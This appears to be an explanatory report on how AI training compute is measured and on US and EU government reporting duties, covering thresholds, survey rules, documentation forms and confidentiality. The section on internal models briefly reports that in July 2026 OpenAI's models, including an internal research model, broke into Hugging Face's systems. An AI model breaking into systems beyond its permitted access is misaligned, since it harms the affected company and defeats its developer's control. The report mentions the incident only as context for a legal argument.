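# Confidential compute reporting to governments and public data on AI training scale

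## Training compute, public datasets and government reports

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and it is the usual measure of a training run's size. Researchers like it because it lets them compare models of very different design on a single scale, and because models trained with more compute have mostly performed better. Since 2023, several governments have required developers to report, or keep a record of, the compute used to train their largest models. Over the same period, the leading developers have published less about their training compute. Figures that once appeared in research papers may now be in government files, or may not have been recorded at all.

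People who want to know how fast AI training is growing work from public data, so it matters whether the figures reported to governments are ever added to that data, and whether outsiders could check them if they were.

### Counting operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, often hundreds of billions of them. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer makes a prediction by multiplying and adding with the parameters, then works backwards from the error to adjust the parameters. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a large open database of AI models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP because chip makers usually do.

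FLOP is a total. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a rate, and it describes a chip or a data centre rather than a model. The relation is that of distance to speed. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, sets it out as a product of four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the share of that peak the chips reach. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train a small language model. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Calculating a training total from the speed of a data centre also requires knowing how long the run lasted and how busy the chips were.

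The other route skips the hardware. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the two passes described above. Going forward, each parameter costs about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Going backward costs about twice as much, so four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

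6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Those round numbers are close to those of a real model. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, but this match shows only that the figures are consistent, because Meta may well have used the same formula.

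In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on any given token, so P in the approximation must be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The approximation gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times too high. Outsiders can make an error this large when a developer doesn't disclose the active count.

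Training compute is also counted for a single model, so even a complete record of it would leave out most of what a developer spends on research computing, which goes to experiments, generating data and models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. It put the share at 12.3% and 22.6% for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods. These are shares of spending, not of operations, and three companies are a small sample. Laws differ on how much of the surrounding work counts toward a model's total.

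### Where the legal thresholds fall

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020, falls well below both. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a study of how skills appear as models grow, lists its training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

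| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Status of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | Reported | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | Set by law | European Commission |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimated | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Reported | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
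| California threshold | 10^26 | Set by law | SB 53 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | Estimated | Epoch AI |

The estimated rows deserve much less trust than the reported ones. OpenAI never published a compute figure for GPT-4, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* page explains that its own number rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. The page uses GPT-4 to illustrate its loosest grade, which allows an error of about 31 times in either direction. Read literally, that would let the true total fall below the EU threshold or above the California one. (Epoch's separate list of models above 10^25 gives the same figure a milder label, "low-precision".)

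Near a threshold, this kind of doubt can determine whether a model is counted as covered. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it believed were smaller but could not rule out. Very few models met the higher threshold at that time. Shen and Lim counted three models covered by California's SB 53 in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer written after the governor signed the law in September 2025. The chart beside that count uses Epoch's data, so readers who wanted to know whom the law covered were relying largely on outside estimates.

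### What a growth trend needs

The simplest way to estimate growth in training compute is to compare two models. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used roughly 1,600 times the compute of GPT-3, released in mid-2020. Over just more than five years, that is average growth of about 4.2 times a year. Fitting a line through many models gives a better estimate. In the November 2026 version of its *Trends in AI* dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere it gives an uncertainty range of 4 to 6 times a year. At 5 times a year, frontier training compute would grow from the EU threshold to the California threshold in about 17 months.

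An analyst drawing such a line needs a date for each model and must know what the date refers to. Epoch uses the day of publication, announcement or release. A government form might record the start of training, or the day the developer expected to pass a threshold. When compute grows 5 times a year, a six-month difference in dates is equivalent to a factor of 2.2 in compute.

The line also needs a compute figure for each model, which is often missing. Epoch AI's *Records* page shows a date for nearly all of the 3,731 models in its database, but a training-compute figure for only 1,429. Stating only that a model exceeded 10^25 FLOP is a poor substitute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 and Grok 4 both exceeded that threshold, but that Grok 4 used about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

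Trends in training compute also depend on which models a series includes. Epoch's dashboard follows the five largest language models at any time, while Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as the ten largest at release. Either choice is defensible, but switching between them partway through a series will produce a bend in the trend that doesn't reflect a real change in AI. If a list uses a fixed legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, more and more middling models will pass it as computing gets cheaper, so the average for listed models can level off while the largest runs keep growing.

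Finally, the error has to be known, at least roughly. Epoch AI grades its records as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, and intends each range as a 90% interval. An error matters less over a longer series. If the Grok 4 estimate could be off by a factor of three either way, the five-year growth rate calculated above lies between 3.4 and 5.2 times a year, which is vague but still informative. If two models are only one year apart, with true growth of 5 times and the same error in the later figure, the measured growth could be anything from 1.7 to 15 times. Rough estimates can therefore show a long trend, but they are close to useless for telling whether growth sped up or slowed down last year, which is often what people want to know.

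Figures held by governments could help most here. The European Commission asks developers for an estimate that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. If the later figure were off by up to 30%, the same one-year comparison would give a result between 3.5 and 6.5.

### Where the public figures come from now

Epoch AI's database uses the developer's published figure for training compute if there is one, and Epoch's own estimate otherwise. Epoch prefers to count operations from the model's architecture and training data, and otherwise works from the chips and the training time. If it has none of this information, it may infer compute from the model's scores on standard tests, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For some prominent models, including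 OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gave no number in its mid-2025 list and judged only that training probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

Compute estimates based on test scores also rely on an assumed relation between compute and performance, so researchers can't use them to study that relation. Epoch warns its users to leave them out of such work.

AI companies have been disclosing fewer figures on training compute. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes the whole industry as opaque about training compute. It was written by researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies each year on how much they reveal. Meta's Llama 3 paper supplied the best-documented row in the table above, but the company did not release a technical report for Llama 4.

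Much policy research relies on a single database, maintained by Epoch. For instance, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will pass various legal thresholds by 2028, and its main source is Epoch's records of about 450 notable models with estimated compute. If the figures for recent models become less accurate, so will forecasts of how many companies a law will regulate.

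### From a government file to a trend line

A confidential report can improve the public data on training compute only if a government collects the figure, the government or the developer releases something usable, and the figure is trustworthy. Each condition can fail without the others, and different evidence bears on each.

Legal texts show part of what governments collect about training compute. A statute may require developers to report a compute figure, require them only to give notice that a model has crossed a threshold, or let them keep the figure on file until an official asks for it. Official records, such as survey forms, notices and an agency's own account of what it did, are needed to establish whether any report arrived. A duty that a later government withdrew before the first deadline would appear in the statute book but contribute no data.

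It is harder to judge whether usable data has been released, because data can be more or less usable. A dated figure for every model would be best for tracking a trend, but a range for each model or the size of the largest run each year might be enough. A list of names would help much less, since it gives no quantities and may give no dates. The confidentiality rules show what officials may publish. For example, the European Commission promises in its guidelines to protect business secrets in the data it obtains while supervising developers. The documents themselves show what officials and companies have published under these laws. The public datasets offer another check, because Epoch keeps notes on where its compute figures come from, so a figure that began in a government filing should be traceable there.

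Governments may be able to publish totals from compute reports while keeping each developer's figures confidential. Statistical agencies already do this for other industries, using rules known as disclosure control to keep any one firm's figure hidden. It is less clear whether this would work for a handful of very large AI developers, because with so few firms, readers could infer a lot about the biggest from the total.

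Every figure in these schemes starts as a total that the developer calculates and reports itself. The Commission lets developers choose their own estimation method but expects them to document their assumptions. Developers have to decide what to count, so two careful and honest companies can report different totals for similar runs. The counting rules show how much room there is for such differences. A less honest developer whose model is just over a threshold also has an incentive to undercount. Addressing this requires research on verification, meaning whether an outsider could confirm a total from evidence other than the developer's own calculations. Even a reported figure that appears in a public dataset to two significant digits can be less accurate than the estimate it replaced.

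## The US federal reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

American AI developers had a federal duty to report on their largest training runs from 30 October 2023, when President Biden created it by signing Executive Order 14110, until 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. During that time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the reports, sent companies one mandatory survey and proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. Companies filed answers, but no compute figure from their answers appears to have been made public.

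### Who had to report, and at what size

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. The first was companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them. These were broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. The second group, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

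A model's dangerous capabilities are hard to predict before training, so the order set numerical thresholds that would apply until the Secretary replaced them. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. It also covered any cluster that was in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and could in theory reach 10^20 operations per second. In 2024, BIS proposed raising the network threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropping the single data centre requirement.

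The thresholds for general models and for clusters fit together. A cluster that just met the condition, running flat out, would reach the model threshold in

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Real training runs fall well short of peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the same run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, so the condition covered sites that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month. Such a cluster would need about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on the peak speed that the European Commission uses for the H100. A cluster half that size could produce a reportable model in about 58 days at 40% utilisation. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

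The biological threshold has no such connection to the cluster test. Training with 10^23 operations would take the same cluster 17 minutes at full speed, so a laboratory could exceed that threshold on far smaller equipment.

The order named a quantity of computing only for the cluster reports, and that quantity was a rate. From such a report, an official could calculate a ceiling on the operations a cluster could perform in a given period. For example, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second can't perform more than about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. To calculate one model's training compute from that ceiling, the official would also need the run's length, its utilisation and the share of the cluster it used, because experiments and other work could occupy much of the cluster.

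The order covered foreign developers indirectly, by directing Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run, but the order did not require it to include the run's size.

### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent its survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that these companies "now must share" vital information with Commerce. Few answers had probably arrived by then, so the announcement is better evidence that the duty existed than that any company had filed. That September,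 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced the proposed rule and called the earlier exercise a "pilot survey".

It is unclear whether the survey included a question about training compute. BIS later wrote that it had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", but did not include the questions. Those requirements cover ongoing and planned training, so a question about total compute would be natural, but the survey could have satisfied the order without one.

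The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had strong powers to get answers. Under the general regulations for its industrial surveys, which BIS reproduces on its website, a company that receives a survey must answer fully and on time. BIS treats an answer as noncompliant if it gives only aggregate information where specifics were requested. BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A company official also certifies in the survey that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge.

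The same regulations let BIS inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, so officials could in principle have checked a self-reported total against a developer's own logs. BIS doesn't appear to have described any such check on an AI developer.

### What the proposed rule asked for

The survey was a one-time exercise, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". BIS therefore proposed a rule on 11 September 2024, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have added section 702.7 to its survey regulations. An American company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring or building a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have had to include everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions,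 and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, plus seven days for any clarification.

The proposal differed from the original order in several ways:

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Biological-sequence models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
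| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 Gbit/s, in a single data centre | Over 300 Gbit/s, no single-site condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly, looking six months ahead |

A six-month look-ahead can warn officials of a powerful model, but it is less useful for measuring a trend because companies delay, resize and cancel training runs. The same run could also appear in two or three notices before it began. To build a time series from these notices, BIS would have had to match each plan to a finished model and replace the planned figures with actual ones.

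The rule did not itself require a company to state a model's training compute. The company had to identify any run above the threshold in its quarterly notice, from which BIS would learn only that the total was more than 10^26. The follow-up questions had to address training activities and their security, the ownership and protection of model weights, red-team results, and other information about safety or national security. This list doesn't explicitly mention compute totals or clusters, even though BIS repeated the order's demand for each cluster's total computing power in its introduction to the rule.

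BIS could still have asked for a total, because under the proposed text its questions "must address, but may not be limited to" the listed topics. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) argued that this would give BIS "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities". OpenAI seems to have had a similar worry, since it asked BIS in its public comment to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. Anthropic's requests were mostly practical: reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, changes to the definitions, and secure handling of the answers. According to Bullock, none of the leading developers that commented opposed mandatory reporting itself.

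Answering a question about training compute would have added little work. A developer must estimate its total to know whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and BIS had proposed a broad definition of training and a rule for counting a combined multiply-and-add as two operations. BIS expected respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, which suggests that BIS expected long written answers.

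BIS gave one public estimate of the rule's reach, that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The lower bound of zero is odd because BIS had already surveyed the industry. Some reported clusters may have fallen short of the new networking condition, or BIS may have chosen a range wide enough to reveal nothing. Either way, the range is of little use for measuring the industry.

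In the one published document where BIS compared real models with the threshold, it cited public data to support its view that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The source was *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, an April 2024 article based on Epoch AI's public dataset. BIS already had survey answers from developers by then. It may well have used those answers privately and cited Epoch because it couldn't publish them, so the citation doesn't show that the government's own data was poor.

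### Why the answers are confidential

The secrecy comes from the law that Biden used to compel the reports. Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War, and section 705 lets the president collect information from industry to assess whether it can support the national defence. Presidents have mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries. (BIS carried out one on artificial intelligence in 1994, according to Bullock.)

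Critics thought the Act was unsuited to continuous reporting on AI. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued in its comment on the rule that the Act is an emergency statute and that the government shouldn't use it outside emergencies for purposes with no direct link to defence production. Bullock replied that Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include areas such as critical infrastructure, and that nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single occasion. He thought this use of the Act was hard to fault legally, though open to criticism as policy.

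Section 705(d) matters more for public data because it prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing what it collects. BIS implements it through 15 CFR 702.3, under which it deems every survey answer confidential. A company doesn't have to ask for this protection or show that release would harm it. Anyone who wilfully breaks the prohibition risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

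The public probably could not obtain developers' answers about their training compute through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Act exempts records that another statute protects from disclosure, and it separately exempts confidential commercial information. Developers would have a good case that both exemptions cover their answers.

The only exception, as BIS described it in the Federal Register notice, is when the president determines that withholding the information "is contrary to the national defense". The president has delegated that decision to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS. The value of the figures to researchers or voters would not be enough to justify such a finding, and Section 702.3 gives outsiders no procedure for requesting one.

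The prohibition less clearly covers totals from which nobody could work out a single company's answer. BIS has published aggregate results from other industrial surveys, but with at most 15 companies, and possibly far fewer, it might have had difficulty producing a total that concealed individual answers. The prohibition did not stop developers from publishing their own figures, since it concerns what they had submitted to BIS.

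The legal texts, including section 702.3, show what the government may release but not what companies filed, which could have been an exact compute total, a rough range or no compute figure at all. The strongest evidence that companies filed reports is the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on 30 October 2024, a year after the order. It reported that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. The White House was advertising its own success, but the claim is fairly specific and fits the reference to "companies that completed the survey" in BIS's notice the month before. Neither document gives the number of companies that answered, names any of them or includes a compute figure.

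### After the revocation

Bullock expected the reporting requirements to last "unless the next presidential administration decides to change course". On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which rescinded Executive Order 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rescission removed the instruction on which the proposed rule depended.

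BIS never put the rule into force. In July 2026, Part 702 in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, still ended at section 702.6, without the proposed 702.7. BIS may not have formally withdrawn the proposal. In early 2026, the page *Docket No. 240905-0231* on FR Tracker, an independent site that follows federal rulemaking, listed no documents other than the original proposal.

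BIS doesn't appear to have said whether it kept, used or destroyed the answers it had already collected. Their confidentiality comes from the Defense Production Act and from survey regulations that predate Biden's order, so revoking the order ended the reporting but did not make the answers public. No count of respondents or total of reported compute appears to have been published under either president.

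Even a full release might have added little to public data on the trend in training scale. The duty applied at 10^26 operations, about 2.6 times the training compute that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. According to BIS, virtually no model in use exceeded that level in September 2024, four months before the revocation. Grok 4, which Epoch puts above the threshold, came out almost six months after the duty ended. The survey answers probably contain more about plans and clusters than about finished models above 10^26. If released, they could still help outsiders check what developers intended to build in early 2024.

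The Defense Production Act's authorities expire unless Congress renews them, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that they lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended the Act to January 2026, and in December 2025 extended it again to September 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a bill to revise the Act passed a House committee by 41 votes to 0 in April. A future president could use a renewed section 705 to order another survey of AI developers. A lapse would make that harder, but it would not by itself make the old answers public, because the exemption for confidential commercial information doesn't depend on the Act.

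### Federal measures in late 2026

No federal duty to report training compute appears to exist in late 2026. The Trump administration has turned instead to voluntary arrangements, and those defined so far aren't based on compute.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models", for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their ability to carry out cyber operations. An efficient model trained with modest compute could qualify when a much larger one might not, so even a public list of covered models, which the order doesn't require, would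 reveal little about the scale of training. Under the order, the framework also can't be interpreted as authorizing mandatory licensing of new models.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments, which the president called "self-policing". The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. They also agreed to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator and to have a board committee oversee the controls.

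These commitments do not include reporting training compute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the internal team and the outside auditors report to the company's board committee, and that the accord sets no common method for the audits. An auditor might well see compute records while checking a company's controls, but the commitments do not provide for sharing those records with a government agency or the public.

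A change could still come from the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, it is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027.

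## What the EU AI Act requires developers to tell the AI Office

Since 2 August 2025, about six months after the American duty ended, the European Union's AI Act has required developers, which it calls "providers", to account for the training compute of general-purpose models they place on the EU market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers, can receive the compute figure in two ways. A provider must notify the Commission, without being asked, when a model meets the condition for systemic risk. Most providers must also record each model's training compute in technical documentation, which they give to the AI Office only on request. The Act doesn't require them to publish the figure.

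### The automatic notification

The Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

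Companies plan their largest training runs in advance, so many will know that a model is going to pass the threshold long before it does. The European Commission's short explainer *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a duty to notify that applies when providers "know they are developing one of the most advanced models". A notification can therefore arrive before training finishes, and any compute total in it would then be a forecast. Article 52 doesn't require a second notification with the final figure.

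The Act doesn't explicitly require the first notification to include a compute figure. The notification must include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". A provider would probably give an estimate of its compute, but evidence that the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP would seem to be enough. For a model the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 50 times the threshold, such evidence would tell the AI Office much less than an estimate would.

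A provider can also argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. If the Commission agrees, it does not classify the model as a systemic-risk model, but it still has the notification. The Commission may therefore know of more models above the threshold than appear on the list of systemic-risk models it must publish.

The Commission can also add a model to the class on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission says in its answers to common questions about the Act that factors other than compute, such as a model's autonomy and use of tools, can be decisive, so a designated model might have used less than 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission designates a model because the provider failed to give notice, it may have no compute figure from the provider.

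The Commission can also change the compute threshold without new legislation. If it raised the threshold to keep up with the industry, developers of models between the old and new levels would no longer have to notify it on the basis of compute. Notification counts from before and after the change would not be comparable.

### The documentation kept on file

The technical documentation is the fuller record. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must draw it up, keep it up to date, and supply it "upon request" to the AI Office and national authorities. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the computing resources used for training, the training time, and the model's energy consumption.

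Providers must give authorities their documentation only on request, so a provider that never receives a request can comply fully without sending it to them. Short accounts of the Act can make the documentation requirement sound like a filing duty. In Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, for example, the Commission explains that all providers must document certain information "and provide it to competent authorities or downstream providers".

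According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

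These conditions would make it awkward to collect compute figures just to follow a trend. The Commission's Code of Practice, discussed below, limits requests to items "strictly necessary" for the AI Office's tasks at the time. An official who wanted to chart the growth of AI training would have trouble showing that every provider's total was necessary for that purpose. Deciding whether to change the 10^25 threshold might be a better justification, since the Act gives the Commission that task and the Commission would struggle to do it well without compute data.

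Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate those risks, deal with serious incidents and protect the models against theft or attack. It doesn't add another compute figure to the documentation.

The European Commission says the Act will not apply until 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 4 all came out before that cut-off. If they reached the EU market at about the same time, their developers have until August 2027 to prepare the documentation. If the AI Office requested every available file in late 2026, it would probably get little on the models that make up most of the public trend.

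### Who receives which figure

The Act doesn't specify how precise a compute figure must be. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to demonstrate compliance, gives more detail. Its transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a template called the *Model Documentation Form*. Signatories must document everything the form lists, though they may use another layout. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way, so the precision required of signatories doesn't automatically bind them.

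The form marks each entry for one or more of three recipients: the AI Office, national authorities, and "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The entries most useful for measuring training scale are these:

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude only | Not included |
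| Method used to measure or estimate compute | Description | Description | Not included |
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip | One of four ranges, from under 1 month to over 6 months | Not included |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures | Same as AI Office | Not included |
| Compute used to run a benchmark task after training | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | Same as AI Office | Not included |
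| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Not included |
| Release dates, worldwide and in the EU | Dates | Dates | Dates |

Downstream developers receive their entries without asking. The AI Office has to request its entries, and national authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office.

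The form has no column for the public. Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation, but signatories make no commitment to do so. (The separate public summary of training content may repeat some of it in condensed form.)

The form records each model's compute and release date, so if the AI Office requested those entries for every model, it could plot a better compute trend than anyone outside the office. Rounding compute to two significant figures introduces an error of at most 5%, well within the 30% that the Commission allows in the estimate.

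The chip-days give the AI Office a second, rougher view of the same run. One example on the form is 2 × 10^5 days of Nvidia H100 use. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumed in its own worked example, this gives

(2 × 10^5 days) × (86,400 seconds per day) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.5 ≈ 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The form requires only one significant figure here, so the true number of chip-days could be anywhere from 150,000 to 250,000. The total would then be between 6.4 × 10^24 and 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the legal threshold.

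National authorities learn much less about compute because they see only its order of magnitude, which spans a factor of ten, or about 17 months of growth at Epoch's estimated rate. The form also doesn't include rounding instructions. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would most naturally count as 10^25, but a company that rounded on a logarithmic scale would write 10^26.

An authority could try to estimate training compute with the standard approximation, using the parameters and training tokens in the first two rows of any model description. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would receive a range of 100 to 500 billion parameters and a rounded figure of 2 × 10^13 tokens. Allowing for the rounding, the estimate could be anywhere from 9 × 10^24 to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is hardly more precise than the order of magnitude.

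The energy entry may reveal more. National authorities receive it to the same precision as the AI Office, along with a description of how the provider measured or estimated it. The form's instructions let a provider that doesn't know its energy use estimate it from the computing resources used. If the description is detailed enough, an authority could reverse that calculation to get a fairly good estimate of total compute. This won't always work, because a provider can enter "N/A" if its cloud or hardware supplier withholds information needed for the energy estimate.

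The form is less suited to mixture-of-experts models, because the approximation uses active parameters and the form only has an entry for total parameters. The AI Office also receives the provider's own compute figure, so it wouldn't need to rely on the approximation.

Article 53(5) empowers the Commission to adopt detailed measurement rules, which could make the figures more comparable. Without such rules, each provider describes its own method on the form.

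### Open models and models kept in-house

Article 53 exempts some open models from the documentation duty. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid documenting a model above 10^25 FLOP by releasing it openly. The exemption also does not affect the duty to notify the Commission.

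Anyone can count the parameters of an open model below the threshold from its published files, and the architecture shows how many are active for each token. But calculating training compute also takes the number of training tokens, which the exemption doesn't require the developer to publish. An exempt developer could therefore leave the compute figure unrecorded while outsiders lack the token count they need to approximate it.

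Under the Code, a company that becomes the provider of a model by fine-tuning someone else's has to document only its own modification. Its file may therefore include the compute for the fine-tuning but not for the much larger run that produced the original, though the company is asked to name the earlier model on the form.

The Act's coverage of models used only inside a company is less clear. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules can apply to a model used for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for third parties, or affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens job applicants for its own developer could meet the second condition. A model that only helps researchers design the next model is a harder case because its connection to a product is indirect.

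Whether the Act covers unreleased models became a more practical question after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's account, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. She argues that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because they never released it.

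The compute figure for an internal model may be hard to get even where the Act covers the model. Under the Code, signatories complete their documentation when they place a model on the market, and a company may argue that it has not done so with a model it keeps in-house. Unreleased models could matter a good deal for measuring scale, since the final training runs for released models accounted for only a minority of research compute spending at the companies Denain and Wu studied.

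### Confidentiality and access to documents

Article 78 restricts what the AI Office can do with a compute figure once it has one. The text on law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 78* requires authorities to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, as well as public and national security and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the reason as "trustful and constructive cooperation". Article 53(7) applies the same protection to the technical documentation.

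Article 78 is narrower than the American rule, which covered every survey answer, because it protects specific interests. A provider that has already published its training compute, for instance, would struggle to describe the figure as a trade secret. An unpublished total for a recent model is much easier to defend as one, because competitors could use it to estimate the developer's costs and methods. Article 78 also contains an exception that refers to EU trade-secrets law, which protects some disclosures by journalists and whistleblowers.

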